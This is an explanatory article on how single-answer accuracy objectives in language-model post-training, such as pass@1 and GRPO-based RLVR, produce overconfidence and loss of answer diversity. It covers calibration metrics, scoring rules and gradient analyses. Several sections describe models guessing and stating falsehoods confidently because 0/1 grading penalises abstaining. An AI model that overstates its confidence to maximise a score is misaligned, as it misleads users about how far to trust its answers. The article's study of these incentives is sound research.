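# Overconfidence from training for the single best answer: pass@1 objectives and the loss of the output distribution

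## Model answers as a distribution, and how confidence is measured

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the reply a user reads is one draw from this output distribution. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to be an assistant or a problem solver. Much of post-training rewards the model for getting one sampled answer right, which can push nearly all the probability onto a single answer, even on questions where that answer is often wrong. The model's confidence then exceeds its accuracy (overconfidence), and other plausible answers, some of them correct, almost never appear even in many samples (diversity collapse). This affects people deciding whether to check a reply and programs that sample many candidate solutions and keep the best.

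Both effects concern probabilities, and researchers measure those probabilities in several ways that do not always agree.

### From tokens to answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The sampling software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. The software can also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always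 picks the most likely token.

The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make a response with probability 0.68. The product shrinks fast with length. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only 0.13, although the model was nearly certain at every step. Some researchers therefore report the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.99 in this case. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which is roughly true only in some cases.

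A more basic difficulty is that many different responses give the same answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", so the answer Paris has probability 0.9. Entropy, a standard measure of spread that is zero when one outcome has all the probability, is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with "computer" and "PC". Probability is split between the two strings even where they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can look less likely than it is.

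The remedy is to add up the probabilities of responses that give the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) formalises this with a collapsing function, which maps each response to an answer class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses mapped to it, and these sums make up the answer distribution. For a mathematics problem, the function might extract the final number, so that a thousand different derivations ending in 42 count as one answer. For free text, which takes more judgement, Kuhn and colleagues group two responses when each implies the other in the context of the question, using a small model trained to detect implication. Researchers can't enumerate every response, so they estimate the sums from a limited number of samples.

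Training can reduce the diversity of a model's wording without reducing the diversity of its answers, and vice versa. A model may use one style of phrasing and still spread its probability over five answers, or it may write many different derivations that always reach the same number. Anyone who claims that a model has lost diversity needs to specify which kind.

### Success in one attempt and in several

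Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. For a single prompt it equals the total probability p of all the correct responses. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, a single attempt usually fails, but 16 attempts include a correct answer with probability of about 0.81.

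Benchmarks report averages over many prompts, and two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A model with p = 0.5 on every prompt has an average pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model with p = 1 on half the prompts and p = 0 on the rest. At k = 16, the first model solves nearly every prompt, while the second still solves only half.

Estimating pass@k takes some care. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples per problem (200 in their case, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and compute

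1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. The tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate c/n into the formula for a known p, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, the unbiased estimate is 0.5 and the shortcut gives 0.44. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so averaging over noisy estimates of p lands below the true value.

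Pass@k also depends on temperature. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so Chen and colleagues tune it for each k. Pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct answer among the k samples, such as unit tests for a program. Without one, a user can take a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer and succeeds only when that answer is correct.

### Three readings of confidence

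Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers obtain it from a language model in three main ways, which *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls logits-based, consistency-based and linguistic. Other papers use different names for much the same division.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. In a multiple-choice question, the model's reply can be a single letter, and the probability of that letter serves as the confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide it by the total probability of all the permitted options, so that probability assigned to other tokens does not lower the confidence. For longer answers, they append a question about whether the answer is correct and divide the probability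 of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

The second way to measure confidence is by agreement among repeated samples. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses at temperature 1, group them into answer classes, and take the most frequent class as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence. If 14 of 20 samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1.

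The third, stated confidence, is a probability that the model writes in its reply. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives an example in which a model answers 897 to 952 − 55 and then writes "61%" or "medium". Most users of a commercial chat product see no other signal of confidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write that only sequence probability exists by construction, and that researchers have to elicit or interpret the other signals.

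These measures can disagree even when each is accurate, often because they measure different things. The probability of one exact string may be tiny while the share of samples reaching the same answer is close to 1. When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its final answer can instead be higher than the agreement among samples. Suppose 12 of 20 samples reach 897 and the other eight reach 907. The final number follows almost automatically from the reasoning before it, so its token probability may be 0.99 in all 20 responses, although the agreement among samples is only 0.6.

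Token probabilities also depend on all the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measures the probability of a fixed answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence estimate. These are two different conditional probabilities, and neither is the correct one. Stated confidence is itself sampled text. The string "90%" appears because it is likely at that point in the reply, and nothing in the sampling procedure ties it to the share of samples that would agree with the answer. Developers can also train stated confidence separately from the answer.

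A report that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete until it specifies the reading.

### Calibration and the scores for it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this to mean that, for every p, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it.

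A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

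Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between each bin's accuracy and its average confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Here is the calculation for 100 answers in two bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
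| | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | | ECE = 0.14 |

Average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.64. ECE equals the difference between them here only because both bins err in the same direction. ECE takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also changes with the number and width of the bins. Assigning a confidence of 0.64 to all 100 answers would give an ECE of zero without any information about which answers are correct.

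That trick does not work on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The answers in the table score 0.25. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin (0.70 and 0.55) lowers the score to 0.225, while the uniform 0.64 scores 0.230. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes how scores like this divide into a calibration loss, here 0.025, and a refinement loss, here 0.225. The refinement loss remains even when confidence matches accuracy, because the confidences do not fully separate right answers from wrong ones.

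The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a rule as proper if the forecaster's expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, whatever that distribution is, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. If an answer is correct with probability t and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − t), so the minimum is at q = t. The log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. Absolute error is not proper, because its expected value, t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q, is linear in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

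AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation; the answers in the table reach 0.58. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to each of 50 correct answers and 0.85 to each of 50 wrong ones. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, but ECE is 0.45, the average of a 0.05 gap for the correct answers and a 0.85 gap for the wrong ones. Conversely, a model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

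ECE can fall after training merely because accuracy rose. If a model gives 0.95 confidence to every answer and its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80, ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15, although the model is just as confident in its wrong answers as before. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and adds a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but in the example every answer is in an overconfident bin, so the measure falls by the same amount. The Brier score also changes with accuracy. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models succeed, shows that a constant forecast equal to the accuracy q has a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.23 at 64% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Any report of these scores should also include accuracy and the average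 confidence in wrong answers.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The loss is cross-entropy, the log score applied to each token. Guo and colleagues note that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution matches the true one, so the objective trains the model to match the whole distribution.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but trains on prompts paired with responses that people wrote or selected. The target is still a distribution, but it is now the distribution of those responses.

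Preference training uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the model that produces the responses, called the policy, to earn high reward. A KL penalty usually discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

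Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward on a prompt is its pass@1. A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of G responses to one prompt, scores each of them, and gives response i the advantage

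A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the response receives this value. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Clipping limits the change in each update, and a KL penalty is often added. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct responses get +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

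Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods. Some researchers propose dropping the division, but this would weaken the signal from rare successes on hard prompts. For example, the lone correct response in a group of eight would get an advantage of 0.875. With or without the division, all correct responses in a group receive the same advantage, however common or rare their reasoning is under the policy.

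## Why maximising single-answer accuracy rewards full confidence

Training with a 0/1 reward maximises pass@1, and its effect on confidence depends on the questions that the model can't settle. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose that, among patients with records like this one, 60% have appendicitis, 30% a kidney stone and 10% a bowel infection. The model sees only the record, so reasoning can't improve on those odds.

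### Accuracy is linear in the model's probabilities

Write p_i for the probability that answer i is correct, given everything in the prompt, and q_i for the probability that the model gives answer i. The model's draw can't depend on facts that are missing from the prompt, so the chance that it gives answer i and is right is p_i × q_i. Summing over the answers gives

expected accuracy = p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + p_3 q_3 + …

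Each unit of probability on answer i adds p_i to the expected accuracy, however much probability is already there. Because the q_i sum to 1, the expected accuracy can't exceed the largest p_i, p_max. It reaches p_max only if all the probability is on the most likely answer, or on several answers that tie for most likely.

For the patient above, a model that samples each diagnosis in proportion to its probability has an expected accuracy of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always answers appendicitis has an expected accuracy of 0.6, but its confidence is 1, whether we measure it by the token probability of the diagnosis or by agreement among samples.

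The incentive to add probability to the most likely answer stays constant until that answer has all of it. Moving one percentage point from kidney stone to appendicitis adds 0.003 to expected accuracy whether the model gives appendicitis 60% or 98%. Even if three answers had a 34%, 33% and 33% chance of being correct, the best policy would give the first answer every time, with confidence 1 and accuracy 0.34. Overconfidence at the optimum is therefore greatest on questions where the most likely answer has the lowest chance of being correct.

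A model can give its best answer without losing its distribution. With greedy decoding, a model that assigns 60/30/10 to three one-token diagnoses also answers "appendicitis" every time and scores 0.60, and its token probabilities still give appendicitis 0.6. (After long reasoning, a majority vote over many samples achieves the same result with more compute.) But reinforcement learning scores responses sampled from the policy. Samples that answer "kidney stone" earn less on average, and training can remove them only by changing the probabilities themselves.

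### Log loss has a different optimum

Now suppose that the training data contain many records like this one, each with the diagnosis that the patient turned out to have, and that training minimises the log loss. The expected loss is

−(p_1 ln q_1 + p_2 ln q_2 + p_3 ln q_3)

Adding a little probability to answer i lowers the loss at the rate p_i / q_i, which shrinks as q_i grows. At the minimum these rates must be equal, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would lower the loss further. Both the p_i and the q_i sum to 1, so equal rates mean q_i = p_i for every answer, which puts the minimum at 60/30/10.

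| Probabilities the model gives (%) | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.60 | infinite |

Accuracy and log loss both improve until the model's probabilities reach 60/30/10. Beyond that point, every gain in accuracy makes log loss worse. Raising the top answer's probability from 98% to 100% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but makes log loss infinite. As Xie and colleagues point out, matching the data distribution is not a goal of reward maximisation.

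Log loss pushes a model towards calibration, even though no real model matches the whole distribution of language. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this. If we multiply the probabilities of all responses above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescale everything to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is the model's total probability for those responses minus their share of the training data. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment has not finished training. This guarantee is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

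The same rescaling affects accuracy very differently. If s multiplies the probability of the most likely answer, the slope of expected accuracy is q_1 × (p_1 − expected accuracy). At 60/30/10 this is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.46) = 0.084, and the slope stays positive until the most likely answer has all the probability.

Log loss also has limits as a target. It fits the model to the frequencies in the data, so if most texts repeat a misconception, a well-fitted model will be confident in it. It also needs repeated draws from the distribution of answers. If each question has one recorded answer and the model trains on the same examples many times, log loss too is lowest when that answer gets probability 1. This is a problem for supervised fine-tuning, and it comes up again under repeated sampling.

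A model that samples from a faithful distribution is also wrong more often than a sharpened one, 54% of the time against 40% in the example. Kalai and colleagues prove a general lower bound on a calibrated base model's errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. So there are good reasons to change a base model's distribution in post-training. The problem with the accuracy objective is that it removes the uncertainty along with the unlikely answers.

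### One uncertain answer, or several correct ones

The patient has one illness, and the model doesn't know which. Puri and colleagues contrast this with the choice of a test. A doctor might order a blood count or a urinalysis to find out more, and either would be appropriate. A grader who accepts either test gives it a reward of 1, so the expected reward is q_1 + q_2, the total probability the model assigns to the two tests. This equals 1 for a 50/50 split, a 90/10 split, or any other distribution over the two tests.

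A model that always orders the blood count is right every time, so it has lost only diversity and is not overconfident. One that always diagnoses appendicitis has lost both the alternative diagnosis of a kidney stone and the information that its diagnosis was doubtful. Puri and colleagues use datasets of both kinds. For one, they take questions that come with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and delete one or both of the relevant ones, which leaves a single right answer but too little information to find it. Another consists of programming tasks that many different programs solve.

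In practice, the distinction between having several valid answers and being uncertain about one is less firm, because spreading probability across answers maximises accuracy only if they tie exactly. Let a_i be the probability that the grader accepts answer i, and q_i the probability that the model gives it. Expected reward is the sum of a_i q_i, which is still linear in the q_i even though the a_i may now add up to more than 1. If the grader accepts the blood count 95% of the time and the urinalysis 94% of the time, the model maximises expected reward only by always ordering the blood count. An incomplete answer key has a similar effect. If the key lists only one of two valid answers, only that one is scored as correct, and the uncertainty is about which one the key lists.

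### Does every optimum put all its probability on one response?

Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim (Proposition 4.1) that, without an explicit entropy term, any optimal policy for a fixed prompt assigns probability 1 to a single response. If that were right, the accuracy objective alone would explain diversity collapse, even among equally correct solutions.

A policy can maximise expected accuracy without collapsing onto a single output. Suppose two derivations of the same theorem are both correct, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Its expected accuracy is 1, the highest possible. Such cases are common, since a mathematics problem with a single right number usually has many correct derivations.

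The proof misuses a theorem about linear programming. The distributions over three responses form a triangle, with a corner for each response. The theorem guarantees that a linear function on the triangle reaches its maximum at some corner, but not that every maximum is at a corner. If two corners tie for the maximum, the whole edge between them is optimal.

Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they work through the optimality conditions in their appendix. They find that an optimal policy gives no probability to incorrect responses, and that any distribution over the correct ones achieves the same value. They then conclude that an optimum *at an extreme point* puts all its probability on one response. The qualified statement is true but close to trivial, because the extreme points of the set of distributions are by definition the ones that put all their probability on one response.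 The main text omits the qualification "at an extreme point".

An optimal policy moves all its probability onto correct responses when it can identify them, but the accuracy objective does not determine how that probability is divided among them. Any small extra term in the objective can determine the division. Even a weak entropy bonus would select an even spread over the correct responses, and a KL penalty would favour their proportions in the reference model. Without such a term, the division depends on the path that training takes, so the explanation for collapse among equally correct answers has to come from that path.

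### Confidence that is justified in training and fails afterwards

Proposition 4.1 would not establish overconfidence even if it were true. It concerns a fixed prompt whose correct responses are known, and a policy that puts all its probability on one of those responses is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence and accuracy are both 1.

Most RLVR prompts, such as mathematics problems, have one fixed answer. Once the model can solve such a problem or has memorised the answer, its p_i is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, so the certainty that the objective produces is justified. A 60/30/10 split arises when the model can't tell apart prompts that have different answers, either because the prompts lack information or because the problems are too hard for it. On those prompts, the objective makes the model overconfident even on the training data.

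A model trained this way can be overconfident on new prompts. Suppose it is nearly certain of its answers to 1,000 training problems and gets them all right. If it gets only 60% of new problems of the same type right but its confidence stays near 1, its ECE on them is about 0.4. No reward during training depended on the new problems, so training did not push the model to be less certain on them. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes it commit early to one line of reasoning on familiar problems may well do the same on unfamiliar ones. Pre-training suffers less from this as long as most passages are new to the model when it first predicts them, because the log loss then penalises confidence that does not generalise.

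Ma and colleagues offer a more formal reason for the carry-over. A model's logits are continuous functions of its input, so a very large margin in favour of one response to a training prompt extends to nearby inputs. But changing one number in a problem can change the correct answer completely, so the model can be nearly certain of a wrong answer. This argument is plausible but only a sketch, because continuity guarantees high confidence in some neighbourhood of the training prompt without determining how large that neighbourhood is. A prompt that differs by one word may lie outside it.

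Their experiment gives the idea some support. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on one collection of mathematics problems and tested it on another, the 2024 AIME competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The calibration error from overconfident bins alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so confidence increased by more than any increase in accuracy. This is consistent with a failure on new prompts, though explanations other than the continuity argument could also account for it.

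### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

If the model is allowed to abstain, abstaining adds one more response to the sum, with a reward of 0 under ordinary grading. An optimal policy never uses a response worth 0 while any other is worth more. Kalai and colleagues prove that when answers are graded 1 or 0 and abstentions get 0, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key. Under any key, at least one response is correct, and there are finitely many plausible responses, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being correct. Even a randomly guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

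Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training that should have stopped it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade each item as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at most. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

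Although benchmarks don't train models, Kalai and colleagues argue that they influence development because developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. For RLVR the link is more direct, because the training reward is itself the 0/1 grade. Still, the result describes the best strategy for a test, and developers can train for something else despite the incentive. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini, which abstains often although accuracy benchmarks penalise it for doing so.

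Grading may be only one of several causes of overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about guessing and adds that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model fitted to their choices rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. If so, fixing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that better models will not eliminate overconfidence by being right nearly always, because some questions cannot be answered at any level of ability.

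Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. For the patient above, t = 0.5 makes the penalty 1, so answering appendicitis has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), so the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and the model should abstain.

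The 2026 paper includes a test of four frontier models from 2025 on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But accuracy minus the error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means that errors fell from 44% of questions to 14%.

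When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved both measures for all four models. The result for plain accuracy is weaker evidence, because abstaining made no sense there and the researchers switched to a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The results without the check are stronger evidence. When the prompt told the models that an abstention was worth 75% or 90% of a correct answer, all four guessed so often that they scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

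Training on such a reward appears to work better than just announcing it, though the evidence is limited. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), RLVR with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward set the trade-off between reducing wrong answers and preserving performance. Someone has to choose that size, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions.

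Giving credit for abstentions also leaves the objective linear. The expected score is a sum of each response's probability times its value, so it is still maximised by giving a single response every time. At t = 0.5 that response is "appendicitis", and at t = 0.75 it is "I don't know". Asking about the same patient at many thresholds would reveal a switch at 0.6, and Kalai and colleagues propose auditing models in roughly this way. But no single reply includes the 0.6, and the kidney stone does not appear at any threshold.

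## How probability concentrates during reinforcement learning

When a prompt has several correct answers, the expected 0/1 reward depends only on their total probability, not on how it is divided among them. Yet reinforcement learning often moves most of that probability to a single correct answer. Updates are larger for answers that are already likely, and each update uses only a few sampled responses, which often include none of the unlikely answers.

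### One step of the softmax gradient

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and that the model has one logit for each. Answers A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the third answer is wrong. The mean reward is 0.7. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit of answer i is

p_i × (r_i − mean reward)

The term in brackets is the advantage, before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. The factor p_i appears because a likely answer is sampled more often and so contributes more to the average update. A gradient step of size 1 has these effects:

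| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | +0.3 | +0.15 | 0.560 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | +0.3 | +0.06 | 0.205 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.235 |

Both correct answers gain probability, but A gains far more, and the ratio of A to B grows from 2.5 to about 2.74. If training continues this way, the wrong answer's probability falls to 1% after roughly 60 steps, when the ratio is about 10, and to 0.1% after nearly 500 more, when the ratio is about 30. The drift slows because the advantage of each correct answer equals the remaining probability of the wrong one, so it shrinks as training proceeds. GRPO divides every advantage on the prompt by the same standard deviation, which speeds up the drift without changing its course. The speed-up is about tenfold at 99% accuracy.

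Among wrong answers, however, the same factor makes the probabilities more even, because the most likely wrong answer loses the most probability.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this gradient and conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable under expected reward, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. For equally rewarded answers with unequal starting probabilities, the example supports this conclusion in the limit, although that may be far beyond any practical training run. They also claim that the initial products of probability and advantage determine which answer wins, but this is false when rewards differ. If A earned 0.9 and B earned 1, A would pull ahead at first. Once the wrong answer's probability was close to zero, the mean reward would exceed 0.9, A's advantage would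 turn negative, and B would catch up.

They also write that the result holds with or without entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding either one changes the objective, and a strong enough bonus or penalty can keep several answers likely.

The paper's clearest demonstration uses a grid with 35 paths to one goal and 7 paths to another with the same reward. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early in training, then moved almost all its probability to the goal with more paths. Failure to explore can't explain that result. A language model is more like the grid than like the three-answer example, because it builds an answer from many token choices and its parameters affect all of them at once.

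### Rare answers and small groups

The step in the table is an average over infinitely many samples. In practice, GRPO might sample eight responses to a prompt, and a correct answer with probability 0.02 is absent from about 85% of such groups (0.98⁸). The advantages in a group sum to zero, so in a model with one logit per answer, the logit of an absent answer does not change while the logits of the correct answers in the group rise. The absent answer therefore becomes less likely relative to them. When it does appear, it can gain a lot in one step, but if its probability has fallen to 0.005 by then, it is absent from 96% of groups.

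*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates this process with a policy over 300 possible responses. Two sets of responses, called modes, are correct and start with high probability. All other responses are wrong. When the modes were the same size and started with equal probability, training on groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples made their probabilities diverge, generally most with the smallest groups. With infinitely many samples, the probabilities stayed equal.

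A second simulation followed modes that had become rare, meaning that a group contained less than one response from the mode on average. Of 900 runs with various group sizes, mode sizes and KL penalties, 832 reached this point within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those recovered within the next 200 steps.

All correct responses in these simulations start with the same logit, so the exact gradient updates them equally, even when one mode contains more responses than the other. Sampling noise must have caused the first imbalance. After that, the factor p_i also gives larger updates to the correct responses that are already more probable. The simulations do not show how much sampling noise and this factor each contribute to the final loss.

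### How noise lowers entropy over many updates

Noise in training updates can reduce diversity even when it favours no answer. If two equally good answers each have probability 0.5, one noisy update might make the split 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. Each answer's probability is still 0.5 on average, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The next update starts from the new split and has no tendency to restore 50/50.

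*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this variance accumulation. It considers a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response. The expected change in the model's parameters is zero, but the paper proves that its expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. In a softmax over two answers, this condition fails once the more likely answer's probability passes about 82%. The theorem therefore explains a tendency towards concentration but does not prove that training ends in complete collapse.

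Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base tested the theory by giving every sample a reward of −1. This penalises likely responses most often, which should usually raise entropy, but the theory predicts that rare, large drops will lower it on average. The entropy curves show such drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce the noise in the advantage estimates also slowed the loss of entropy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, so this slowing is hard to explain unless noise contributes to the loss. However, the listed settings for both sets of experiments give only one random seed.

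A fall in entropy need not mean that correct answers have become less diverse. Huang and colleagues split a policy's entropy into three parts, where a is its accuracy:

entropy = uncertainty about right or wrong + a × (entropy among correct responses) + (1 − a) × (entropy among wrong responses)

In their runs, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose wrong responses have an entropy of 30 and correct ones an entropy of 10, and both stay fixed. Raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8 then lowers total entropy from 22.7 to 14.5, although the correct responses are as varied as before. Only a fall in the entropy among correct responses would indicate the collapse discussed here.

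### Is the objective at fault, or the sampling?

In all these analyses, an unlikely correct answer can lose probability even when it earns the same reward as a likely one, and the loss happens as accuracy rises. Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss to the objective itself. Li and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, regard the objective as neutral between correct answers and attribute the loss to noise in the updates.

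Much of the disagreement comes from two different definitions of a perfect update. Sinha and colleagues take an exact gradient step in the logits. Huang and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest expected reward after a penalty for distance from the current one. Their update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. With the table's total of 0.765 for correct answers, it would give A 0.547 and B 0.219, keeping their ratio at 2.5. Li and colleagues similarly note that, at the optimum under a KL penalty, equally rewarded responses keep their proportions from the reference model.

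When A starts ahead, the objective combined with gradient steps in the logits forces A to gain on B, though the objective alone does not. Larger groups would reduce the noise but would not remove the drift in the exact gradient. Neither idealised update precisely describes the training of a real language model, and noise and drift can both operate in the same run.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also identifies two causes, selection bias and reinforcement bias. Selection bias is the sampling problem, in which a correct response that is never sampled never earns its reward. Reinforcement bias means that a correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had, which leaves the ratios between correct responses unchanged. If the probability of one correct response rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of another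 from 0.2 to 0.24, the first gains more probability but is still 2.5 times as likely as the second. In the paper's model, therefore, only selection bias can remove diversity among correct responses.

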